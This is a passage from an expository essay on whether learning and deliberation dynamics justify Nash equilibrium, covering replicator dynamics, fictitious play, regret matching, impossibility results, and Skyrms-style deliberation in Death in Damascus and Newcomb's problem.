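The even mix is now unstable. If slightly more than half of the owners and slightly fewer than half of the intruders are hawks, fighting benefits owners but not intruders, so the gap widens until all the owners are hawks and all the intruders are doves. The payoff table is the same as before, but the pattern of who meets and copies whom has changed, and that pattern determines which equilibrium the players reach. This is perhaps the best small example for the view that learning is basic, because the game as equilibrium theorists define it does not include the information that decides the outcome.

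In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a definition that captures some of this stability without an equation of motion. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the payoff of strategy *s* against strategy *t*. Then *s* is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy *t*,

- *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *s*), and
- if these are equal, *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*).

In other words, *s* must be a best response to itself. If a newcomer does equally well against *s*, then *s* must also do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Strategy A fails in the earlier game because B does as well as A against A, and better than A against B. The even mix in Hawk-Dove passes. Against a newcomer who plays Hawk with probability *q*, it earns 2(½ − *q*)² more than the newcomer earns against itself.

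The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy is still static. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that such definitions do not typically refer to the process by which strategies change, but that a theorist who models the process explicitly can use the ordinary mathematics of stability and needs no special definition. Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1982 that a game may have no evolutionarily stable strategy, in which case the population cycles indefinitely, or several, in which case its present state depends on where it started.

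### Play that never settles

Rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. The expected payoff is *s* − *p* for rock, *r* − *s* for paper and *p* − *r* for scissors. The average payoff is zero because every win is someone else's loss, so under the replicator dynamic each strategy's payoff equals the proportional growth rate of its share.

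The three growth rates add up to zero. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, the product *r* × *p* × *s* never changes. At the equilibrium, where each share is 1/3, the product is 1/27. A population that starts with half playing rock and a quarter playing each of the others has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach the equilibrium and instead circles it forever on a closed curve.

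The population's path depends on the stakes. If a win is worth 2 and a loss is worth −1, the product rises steadily and the population spirals in to the even mix. If a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. Yet the even mix is the only Nash equilibrium in all three games, so listing the equilibria does not distinguish a population that settles from one that circles or one that moves steadily away.

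Such cycles occur in nature. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* mentions the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males cooperate to outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. The proportions of the three types cycle as the model predicts.

Play can also cycle when players do more than copy each other. In fictitious play, a rule that George Brown proposed around 1950, each player counts what the other has done, treats the past frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays a best response. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which two players who follow this rule never settle. In one version, each player names a colour. Row earns 1 if the colours match, and Column earns 1 if he names the colour that comes after Row's in the order red, green, blue and back to red.

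| | Column: red | Column: green | Column: blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: red** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: green** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: blue** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each colour a third of the time. Suppose that both start with red and that a player who is indifferent repeats her last choice. Column sees that Row has played red, so he moves to green. Row keeps playing red until Column's greens outnumber his reds, and then she moves to green too. Column stays with green until Row's greens outnumber her reds, and then moves to blue. The players keep cycling through the colours forever.

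The runs between these changes last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66, 98 and 145 rounds, and they keep growing. A player changes colour only when the opponent's new colour has overtaken the old favourite in the count. The old favourite had a long run, so the new one needs a longer run to overtake it. The growing runs also prevent the frequencies from settling. After 118 rounds Row has played red 64% of the time and green 9%, but after 282 rounds the figures are 27% and 62%.

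Shapley's players are easy to criticise for how they predict each other. In the run of 66 rounds, both choose green and Column earns nothing, but he stays with green because red is still Row's most frequent choice so far. Anyone watching could see that he should switch to blue at once. Fictitious play in effect assumes that the opponent draws from a fixed distribution, which is false when the opponent is also learning. The example therefore shows that players who best respond to beliefs based on the record of play can fail to reach equilibrium, but it leaves open whether players with better beliefs would reach it.

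Wagner looked for the simplest setting in which learning fails and found one with two strategies and a single equilibrium. Strategy 1 earns 1 against itself and 2 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 3 against strategy 1 and 1 against itself. If *x* is the share playing strategy 1, its advantage over strategy 2 is 1 − 3*x*, so the equilibrium is at *x* = 1/3. Everyone revises at the same time by imitating others, and successful strategies attract more imitators. Each round multiplies the odds of meeting strategy 1, *x*/(1 − *x*), by e raised to the power *β*(1 − 3*x*). Wagner calls *β* a measure of myopic rationality because a larger *β* brings the population closer to switching all at once to the current best response.

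With *β* = 1 the population converges to the equilibrium. With *β* = 3.5 it settles into a cycle of four states, and with *β* = 15 a cycle of three. With *β* = 5 its path is chaotic and never settles into a repeating pattern. From a start of 10%, the share playing strategy 1 goes to about 79%, then 0.4%, 37% and 26%. Wagner confirmed the chaos by computing Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two nearly identical starting points move apart. He found positive exponents for part of the range of *β*, which means that the points separate exponentially there.

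Sharper responses make matters worse here, but the failure to converge depends on everyone revising at once and overshooting. If people revised one at a time, *x* would rise whenever it was below 1/3 and fall whenever it was above, so it would converge. Wagner accepts that simultaneous revision is unrealistic in some settings, though not in all. High-school students, for example, choose their clothes each morning and can't change them until the next day. He also cites chaos in models with continuous revision, including games with four strategies under the replicator dynamic.

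Different learning rules can also behave differently in the same game. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of rules that includes fictitious play and a form of the replicator dynamic as special cases. In matching pennies, fictitious play converges to the equilibrium and the replicator dynamic circles around it. Giving the players a limited memory reverses both results. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the familiar rules lead away from cooperation. However, players who reinforce actions that brought good payoffs, and never consider what payoff the other action would have brought, can settle into mutual cooperation.

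In that last case, learning settles on a stable result that is not a Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker objection to equilibrium than it seems, because the players get there by ignoring a question that any rational player would ask. But it shows how much the result depends on the learning rule. Anyone who wants to base rational choice on learning has to specify the rule, and the game's payoffs don't determine it.

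### Where learning does reach equilibrium

Learning does converge to equilibrium in some kinds of game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play the frequencies of the players' choices converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Koichi Miyazawa proved the same in 1961 for two-player games in which each player has two strategies, whatever the payoffs. Neither result covers Shapley's game, which gives each player three strategies and is not zero-sum.

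Potential games are another favourable case. In these games, a function of everyone's choices, called the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff does when that player alone changes strategy. If the players take turns, and each changes strategy only when doing so improves her payoff, every change raises the potential. With finitely many combinations of strategies, the potential cannot rise forever, so the players eventually stop. They stop only when nobody can improve alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Economists use potential games to model traffic, among other things, because each driver's delay depends on how many others choose the same road.

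Potential games are rare among all possible games, but convergence may not be. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had shown that when each player knows only her own preferences and what everyone did in the last round, no simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) in every game that has one. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) asked how often such rules fail.

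Their positive result uses a rule under which each player randomly either moves to a best response or stays put in each round. Without the randomness, two drivers who meet on opposite conventions would both adjust at once and swap sides round after round. If each sometimes stays put, eventually only one will move. In the same way, whenever some sequence of best responses, made by one player at a time, leads to an equilibrium, the players will eventually follow one by chance. Johnston and colleagues proved that such sequences exist from every starting point in all but a small fraction of games with a pure equilibrium. That fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, as long as the number of actions per player stays small in comparison.

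This is good evidence that the examples of endless cycling are not typical of games with many players. The evidence has limits, most of which Johnston and colleagues state themselves. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the fraction of games that are exceptions does not shrink to zero. The theorem also does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is mixed. Finally, the count treats every ranking of the outcomes as equally likely, but the games people play may be a very unrepresentative sample.

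Regret-based rules have a convergence guarantee in every finite game, but the guarantee is for correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell published the best known of these rules, regret matching, in 2000. For each alternative to her last action, a player calculates how much more she would have earned on average if she had played the alternative every time she chose that action. She then switches to each alternative that has positive regret with a probability proportional to that regret, and repeats her last action with the remaining probability. When everyone follows the rule, the players' regrets shrink towards zero, and the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

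A player without regrets is in the same position as one who has no reason to disobey the mediator. Suppose the drivers at the one-lane bridge have met 300 times, and each of the three outcomes in the mediator's lottery has occurred 100 times. The first driver earned 800 from the 200 meetings in which she yielded, and would have earned only 700 by going in all of them. She has no regret about the 100 times she went either, so their history meets the same condition as the lottery.

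This may be the best positive result for the view that learning comes first. Players who match their regrets reach the same set of outcomes as Aumann's players by tracking how much better they would have done with other actions. They need neither the common prior nor the common knowledge of rationality that Aumann assumed, and they don't need to know one another's payoffs.

But the theorem concerns the record of play as a whole, and daily play may look nothing like it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists studies in which learners' average behaviour converges while their actual strategies diverge, repeat or move chaotically. In the rock-paper-scissors population, for example, each strategy's average share over a full circuit is exactly 1/3, but a player who joins on a day when half the population plays rock should play paper.

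### Whether any process always reaches Nash equilibrium

Economists often defend Nash equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it. Milionis and colleagues proved that in some games, no continuous rule that determines the players' future mixed strategies from their present ones will lead them to equilibrium from every starting point. The result covers rules that use everyone's payoffs and rules that do not resemble learning, but not rules that involve chance or depend on earlier play.

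They also had to define convergence carefully, since a process can have the right fixed points and still cycle around them. By their definition, a process converges to equilibrium if the Nash equilibria are its only chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if the process can return the players to it with occasional, arbitrarily small nudges. Fixed points and states on a cycle are both chain recurrent.

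The proof uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had studied.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top–Left, Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left are all equilibria. Each differs from the next in only one player's choice, as does the last from the first. Every mixture of two neighbours in this cycle is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop in the space of mixed-strategy pairs.

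Milionis and colleagues use algebraic topology, but one can picture the central idea. The space of mixed-strategy pairs has no holes, so a sheet can stretch across the loop, with the loop as its edge. Suppose a process carried every state to the loop. After enough time, the whole sheet would lie very close to the loop, while its edge still ran once around. That would require tearing the sheet, which a continuous process cannot do. So some starting points never lead to the loop.

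Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility theorem to approximate equilibria, in which each player's payoff is within a small amount *ε* of the best available. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, their method works for *ε* up to about 0.09. This version holds for a whole region of games around the original one, so randomly chosen payoffs have some chance of producing a game in that region. However, they acknowledge that Hart and Mas-Colell had already described a process that uses randomness to reach approximate equilibria almost certainly.

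Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, further narrow the scope of the theorem for exact equilibria, although two of them had helped to prove it. They point out that the Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate. A two-player game is non-degenerate if no mixed strategy that uses *k* actions has more than *k* actions as best responses. In this game, if Row plays only Middle, all three of Column's actions are best responses. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and a slight random change to the payoffs would break the loop into separate points.

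The theorem's standard of convergence is also strong, because it requires all the equilibria on the loop to be equally good places for a process to end up. Suppose a process instead moves the players straight towards one of these equilibria from wherever they are. Every starting point then leads to a Nash equilibrium, and the same method works in any other game, but the process fails the theorem's test because it moves players away from the other equilibria on the loop.

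Biggar and colleagues use this direct route as one of two families of convergent processes. The other family exists in every non-degenerate game and can lead to any of the equilibria. It divides the space into regions, assigns an equilibrium to each, and moves players towards the equilibrium of their region, blending the directions near the boundaries to keep the motion continuous. So in almost all games, there is no topological obstacle to reaching exact equilibrium.

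The direct route removes that obstacle but introduces another. The players must know which way to move, and Biggar and colleagues show that working this out is as hard as finding the equilibrium. From any state, the equilibrium lies on the line in the direction of motion, and they give a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. So if the players could compute a single step quickly, anyone could find a Nash equilibrium quickly in any two-player game. Computer scientists strongly doubt that this is possible. It would mean that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, contains all of PPAD, the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

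The other family has a similar flaw. If a game has only one equilibrium, every state moves straight toward it, but if there are several, the blending bends the motion so that almost no state moves directly toward any of them. A computer could then almost always tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium by testing one random state. That problem is NP-hard, so the complexity classes NP and RP would be equal, which few computer scientists expect.

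Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty is general, in that a process with quickly computable steps could reach Nash equilibrium in every game only if P equals PPAD. They have not proved this, but they did prove that such a process cannot have a quickly computable measure of its progress unless PPAD collapses into a smaller class called CLS. The full conjecture is harder to prove because the process might need exponentially many steps, so its existence would not immediately give a fast way to find equilibria. They also show that one common proof method, which treats the process as a black box and only queries it at chosen points, is unlikely to succeed.

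No one has yet proved that learning cannot reach Nash equilibrium in almost all games, but no tractable process is known to do so. The processes that are guaranteed to reach equilibrium do so only because their designer found it first and wrote it into the rule, so they don't support the hope that learning will justify equilibrium.

### Taking long-run behaviour as the solution

Biggar and colleagues conclude that game theorists should consider replacing Nash equilibrium as the solution of a game. They take up a 2019 proposal by Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in which an analyst chooses a probability distribution over the players' initial mixed strategies, runs the replicator dynamic, and records how likely the players are to end up in each attractor. An attractor is a set of states that the dynamic approaches in the long run, and it may be a single equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated.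 The "meaning" of the game is the function that maps each initial distribution to the resulting distribution over attractors.

Nash's example with two equilibria, A and B, shows how this would work. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which the two players choose A. The payoffs give

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(8*y* − 3) and d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(8*x* − 2).

A curve through the mixed equilibrium, at *x* = 1/4 and *y* = 3/8, separates the starting points that lead to A from those that lead to B. If all starting points are equally likely, the probability of reaching A is about three quarters. Harsanyi and Selten also favoured A, but they needed special rules to select it and gave B no weight. The new proposal includes both outcomes in the solution, and a different initial distribution would change their probabilities.

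The proposal avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria, and it covers games in which play never settles. No one knows whether it can be computed in large games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that fast methods exist for describing the attractors and for finding which one a given starting point leads to, but these conjectures are also open.

It also gives the replicator dynamic a special status that needs defending. Biggar and colleagues call it a natural model of behaviour, and it is the limit of multiplicative weights, a widely used learning algorithm, as the steps become small. But in matching pennies, players using fictitious play would converge, while the replicator dynamic cycles. The "meaning" of that game therefore depends on which dynamic is chosen, and the payoffs do not determine that choice.

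Players who understood the theory could also make it fail. In the circling rock-paper-scissors population, someone who knows the cycle can see when paper is about to become common and switch to scissors early. If everyone did this, the population would stop following the replicator dynamic and the prediction would fail, much as a theory that recommended rock to both players would. A theorist can build this foresight into the learning rule, but that produces a new dynamic whose long-run behaviour has to be worked out again.

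## The view that deliberation is itself a dynamic process

Some philosophers treat the deliberation of a single ideal agent as a dynamic process. They start from Newcomb's problem, where a chooser who notices which way she is leaning gains evidence that may change which act looks best. This process doesn't require imitation, mistakes or repeated play, so an equilibrium theorist can't dismiss it as a feature of limited agents.

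The philosopher James Joyce (2009) defends the view in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* with a requirement he calls Full Information. Under this requirement, an agent should act on her expected values only when they take into account all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Her own inclinations are usually not evidence of that kind. Someone who notices that she is leaning towards tea, for example, learns nothing about the tea. But in some problems, an agent's inclinations are important evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

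### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death will go to the city listed in an appointment book, which was compiled weeks ago from very reliable predictions of where the man will be. Whichever city the man expects to choose, he has reason to think Death will be there, so the other city looks safer.

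The example is more instructive when the payoffs are unequal. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and a doctor in Aleppo saves half of the people Death visits there. Meeting Death in Aleppo then has an expected value of 5.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 10 |
| **Go to Aleppo** | 10 | 5 |

Let *p* be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. He trusts the book completely, so *p* is also his probability that Death will be there. By CDT, staying is worth 10*p* and going is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 10 − 5*p*. The advantage of going is therefore 10 − 15*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 2/3 and negative when it is above.

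Skyrms (1990) developed a general model of such reasoning in the book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, describes how it works:

1. The agent starts with a probability for each act, which together make up her state of indecision.
2. She calculates the expected value of each act from her present beliefs. She also calculates the value of the status quo, which is the average of these values weighted by the probabilities of the acts.
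3. She adjusts the probabilities by a rule that "seeks the good". Such a rule raises an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and it raises the total probability of all the acts that are better.
4. She revises her beliefs about the world in light of the new probabilities, and goes back to the second step.

A deliberational equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, where another round would change nothing.

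One of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic, multiplies each act's probability by its expected value and divides by the value of the status quo. It is a step-by-step version of the replicator dynamic. If the man starts at *p* = 0.5, going is worth 7.5, staying 5 and the status quo 6.25, so *p* rises to 0.5 × 7.5/6.25 = 0.6. The next values are 0.636, 0.652 and 0.660, and *p* approaches 2/3, where both acts are worth 6⅔. If he starts at 0.9, *p* falls to the same point.

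Other rules that seek the good have the same equilibrium here, but they don't all reach it. A man who became certain of whichever act looked better at the moment would never stop changing his mind about which city to go to. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that continuous adjustment is sure to converge in this problem, while adjustment in separate rounds may need damping to do so.

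### Ratifiable choices

Neither city survives a test that Richard Jeffrey added to his theory in 1983. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Write *U*(*B* | *A*) for the causal expected value of act *B*, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she will do *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable when

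*U*(*A* | *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*.

This is a one-person equilibrium condition, because *A* must be a best response to the beliefs that choosing *A* would support. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets it. If the chooser supposes that she takes one box, taking one is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. If she supposes that she takes both, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. In Death in Damascus, neither act meets the condition. If the man supposes that he goes to Aleppo, going is worth 5 and staying is worth 10. If he supposes that he stays, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 10.

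Skyrms proved that an agent can be sure of making a ratifiable choice if she knows that she will receive some information, take it into account and then maximise expected value, and also knows which act she would choose after each thing she might learn. If an act is best on every occasion when she would choose it, it is also best given only that she chooses it. Aumann's theorem about correlated equilibrium uses the same step, with each player's private information in place of hers.

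The man in Damascus has no ratifiable act, so he can't satisfy these assumptions, even though they look modest because the information may come from thinking alone. If he doesn't know how he would break a tie, he can still know that he will maximise expected value, but only if he gives the two cities exactly the probabilities at which their expected values are equal.

### Acting on a tie

At *p* = 2/3 the man has finished deliberating, but both acts look equally good. Philosophers who accept Skyrms's model disagree about what he should do next.

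Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. As Armendt explains, Arntzenius therefore requires her to be in deliberational equilibrium when she decides, and treats her state of belief as a mixed act. On this view, the man would go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Arntzenius regards the model of deliberation as only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists, because an ideally rational agent would have the right probabilities from the start. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected values, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

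Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that critics of CDT have agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. Under Full Information, the man should wait until he reaches equilibrium, because each calculation before then gives him information he hasn't yet used. At equilibrium he may pick either city. He will regret whichever he picks, but Joyce finds nothing wrong with that when no act is ratifiable.

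Armendt holds that CDT applies at every moment to the agent's current beliefs, without requiring equilibrium or full information. If the last camel leaves while *p* is still 0.5, the man should take it, because by his present beliefs going is worth 7.5 and staying is worth 5. More thought might have been worthwhile, but thinking takes time and effort. Armendt adds that someone who can see a tie coming may as well just pick, and that Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this shortcut.

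Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt differ most over whether the path of deliberation matters. In a 2009 talk, Joyce also described deliberation as a crutch and said that equilibrium is what matters. Arntzenius and Joyce therefore defend something close to an equilibrium theory for one person. For Armendt, two men with the same payoffs and the same opinion of Death's book might rationally do different things because one of them thought for longer.

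But Joyce needs the process to explain what is wrong with acting out of equilibrium. An agent at *p* = 0.5 has calculated correctly, and going to Aleppo is best by her present beliefs, but Joyce objects that she could learn something by noticing this. An ideal agent might do so instantly, but the objection would still be about evidence she had failed to use. This is probably the best argument for giving dynamics a place in ideal rationality, because it derives the equilibrium condition from a requirement on learning.

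### What a final state of indecision is

The man at *p* = 2/3 will be in one city or the other tomorrow, so something has to turn his indecision into an act. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz prefers to treat indecision as a state of mind that causes acts as if by chance, with probabilities that match how strongly the agent leans toward each act. *Dicing with death*, an earlier post on the same blog, quotes Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

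Schwarz asks what happens if Death can also predict how that device will turn out. Skyrms values a state of indecision at the average of the acts' expected values, which is 6⅔ here. But if Death is always in the right city, the man has a 2/3 chance of getting 5 and a 1/3 chance of getting 0, for an average of 3⅓. Deciding on either city looks better, because by his present beliefs each is worth 6⅔. So he has a reason to decide, but as soon as he settles on a city, the other looks better. This version of the problem has no equilibrium. A follower of EDT or FDT would go to Aleppo and expect 5.

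One could say instead that the final state is only a set of beliefs about what one will do, so there is no hidden mechanism for Death to predict. Schwarz replies that the theory would then fail to connect the agent's beliefs and desires with what she does. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and these instructions would not specify what the agent does when no act is ratifiable.

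A commenter on the post objected that indecision should not count as an option, since a theory that treated it as one would both require and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that it isn't a further option, but held that any theory offering indecision as a solution must take into account the disadvantages of being undecided. He considers whether every choice is irrational in such cases, whether decision theory gives no advice about them, or whether it needs a backup rule, but doesn't settle on an answer. The difficulty is serious for anyone who makes equilibrium a condition of rational choice. Armendt avoids it because his theory gives advice at every moment, whether or not there is an equilibrium to reach.

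### Deliberation in Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have used deliberation to argue that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the chooser felt a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million was in the opaque box. Once she knew whether she felt it, her choice would be no further evidence about the box's contents, and even EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

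Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational chooser always has a substitute for the tickle in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. This substitute is now called a metatickle. Whatever the predictor detected in her can affect a rational choice only through those beliefs and desires, so if she knows them fully, her choice is no further evidence. Jeffrey similarly argued that an agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, when she already knows nearly everything her choice could reveal.

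Neither of them explained in enough detail how the chooser reaches that point, and in Skyrms's 1982 model of the process, she does not always reach it. Let *x* be her probability of taking both boxes. Let *g* be her probability of a million given that she takes one box, minus her probability of a million given that she takes both. EDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by $1,000,000 × *g* − $1,000, so one-boxing looks better whenever *g* is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that *x* moves towards whichever act has the higher evidential value, and that *g* shrinks to zero as *x* approaches 0 or 1. The second assumption expresses the idea that someone nearly certain of her choice learns little by making it.

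Suppose, for example, that *g* = 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. One-boxing looks better, so *x* falls, and *g* falls with it. At *x* ≈ 0.0003, *g* is down to 0.001 and the acts tie. If *x* fell any further, two-boxing would look better and *x* would rise again, so she stops there, about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. She becomes certain of taking both only if she starts out at least 99.97% sure that she will take both.

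Eells responded with a model in which an urgent need to act pushes the chooser out of indecision. Huttegger objects that an attitude to haste is not part of the chooser's preferences about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. It is also unclear whether urgency would push the chooser towards taking two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger instead drops the assumption that *g* depends on *x*. According to the metatickle defence, the correlation disappears as the chooser learns about herself, which she might do while still undecided. At Skyrms's stopping point the acts tie, but her choice is still evidence about the box, so she has a reason to continue deliberating. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities behind *g* are variables in their own right. They move towards each other as she deliberates, and once they are equal they stay equal.

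The chooser may still lean towards one box at first. If *g* starts at 0.8 and halves every minute, it takes just under ten minutes to fall below 0.001. After that two-boxing looks better, and *x* rises towards 1. Huttegger shows that deliberation ends in two-boxing from almost every starting point, and that the result doesn't depend on the exact equations. The general model doesn't determine what the chooser ends up believing about the million.

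Much of this result comes from the assumption that the correlation disappears. Once *g* is zero, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities and must agree. With the usual payoffs, deliberation has to remove nearly all of the correlation for the two theories to agree. If *g* stopped falling at 0.01, one-boxing would still look better to EDT by $9,000.

Huttegger accepts that *g* may stop short, for example if the chooser believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she cannot discover by reflection. He says that such a chooser does not see herself as acting with "integrity", which would mean choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her values and the decision rule she accepts. He claims a reconciliation only for agents who do see themselves this way. David Lewis had objected to the metatickle defence on the grounds that decision theory should also advise people with imperfect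 self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that a comparison of two theories at their best should assume agents who can follow them. This is a fair way to compare ideals, but it excludes the chooser who has good reason to think the predictor understands her better than she understands herself.

The reconciliation also fails for a chooser who is certain that the predictor is right. In his essay on ratifiability, Skyrms proved that no coherent model of deliberation in which conditional probabilities change continuously makes EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. An agent who raised a probability from zero would be open to a set of bets that she was sure to lose. So if she gives zero probability to a mistaken prediction, *g* stays at 1 for as long as she is undecided. Skyrms allows that a defender might rule out such starting beliefs as irrational.

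*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10, death 0, and travelling to Aleppo costs 1. Let *s* be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *a* her probability that he is there given that she goes. By EDT, staying is worth 10*s* and going is worth 9 − 10*a*, so staying is better when *s* + *a* is above 0.9. The comparison depends on the sum of *s* and *a*, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, which deliberation reduces to zero. If *s* and *a* approach each other at the same speed, their sum never changes.

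The act that looks better at the start therefore looks better throughout, and the traveller becomes certain that she will choose it. If Death is 99% reliable whichever act she chooses, *s* is 0.01 and *a* is 0.99, so she stays. If he were 99% reliable about people who stay but only 80% reliable about people who go, the sum would be 0.81, and she would go. A causal deliberator instead ends in a tie. When Death is 99% reliable about both acts, Khan places the tie at a 0.474 probability of going, although these figures seem to put it nearer 0.45. An evidential deliberator who started elsewhere could reach that state only if the two probabilities moved at unequal speeds and met at exactly the right moment. Khan considers such an agreement forced, and the only apparent reason to choose those speeds is to reach that answer.

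### Players who deliberate about each other

Skyrms also applied his model to games in which the players have common knowledge of one another's starting probabilities and rules of adjustment. In each round, each player can work out what the others will conclude and use that as her new estimate of what they will do. Harper reports Skyrms's result that, in such games, all the players are at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

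This is an account of how rational players might come to have the matching beliefs that Aumann and Brandenburger assumed. But it assumes that players already have matching beliefs about where everyone starts, and the starting point can decide the outcome. Harper uses a game in which Row complies with a demand or defies it, and Column plans either to be aggressive or to back down if defied.

| | Column is aggressive | Column backs down |
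|---|---|---|
| **Row complies** | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| **Row defies** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Row complies and Column is aggressive, but this equilibrium depends on a threat that Column would have no reason to carry out. If all the probabilities start at 0.5, the Darwin dynamic moves the players away from it. After three rounds, the probability that Row defies is 0.624 and the probability that Column backs down is 0.782, and both approach 1.

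Harper's claim that this happens from any start that gives backing down some chance is too strong. If defying and backing down both start at 10%, the probability of defying falls to about 2% and then to 0.5%. Column loses almost nothing by being aggressive against someone who is nearly sure to comply, so the probability of backing down stops rising at about 11%, and the threat works.

Another question is whether the steps are rational. Under Jeffrey's rule, an agent who learns only how likely her own acts are keeps her other probabilities *given* each act fixed. Harper checked the Darwin dynamic against this rule. Between the second and third rounds, Row's probability of defying rises from 0.545 to 0.624, and her probability that Column will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. For both changes to fit Jeffrey's rule, Row would have to assign an impossible probability of 1.2 to Column backing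 down given that she defies. Skyrms appealed to more general conditions of coherence that don't require Jeffrey's rule, but they do less to explain why an agent should take these particular steps.

Joyce found that the method of updating can affect where deliberation ends even for one person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent may shoot at a king, which is worth 10 if she hits, −10 if she misses and 0 if she refrains. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Those with the lesion shoot 70% of the time, and those without it shoot 10% of the time. The two acts have equal expected value when she thinks it equally likely that she has the lesion or lacks it. If she holds fixed the probability of having the lesion given each act, she reaches this point with a 0.6 probability of shooting. If she instead holds fixed the probability of shooting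 given that she has or lacks the lesion, she reaches it with a 0.4 probability. Joyce prefers the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. He can permit both acts under either method, but someone who treats the final state as a mixed act would have to choose a different mixed act under each.

Harper's main criticism concerns another game, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson had studied. The first player can opt out, play left or play right. The second player moves only if the first doesn't opt out, and cannot see whether the first played left or right.

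| | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First opts out** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **First plays left** | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **First plays right** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose each player's strategies start out equally likely. Opting out is worth 1 to the first player, and left and right are worth 0.5 each, so she moves towards opting out. Left and right remain equally likely for her, so the second player has no reason to prefer either side. The players settle on a Nash equilibrium in which she opts out.

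Harper argues that rational players would both play left. The first player could not sensibly settle on right, because the second player's best reply would leave her with −1 when she could have had 1 by opting out. If the second player gets to move, he should therefore infer that she played left and play left too. She can foresee this, so she expects 3 from playing left.

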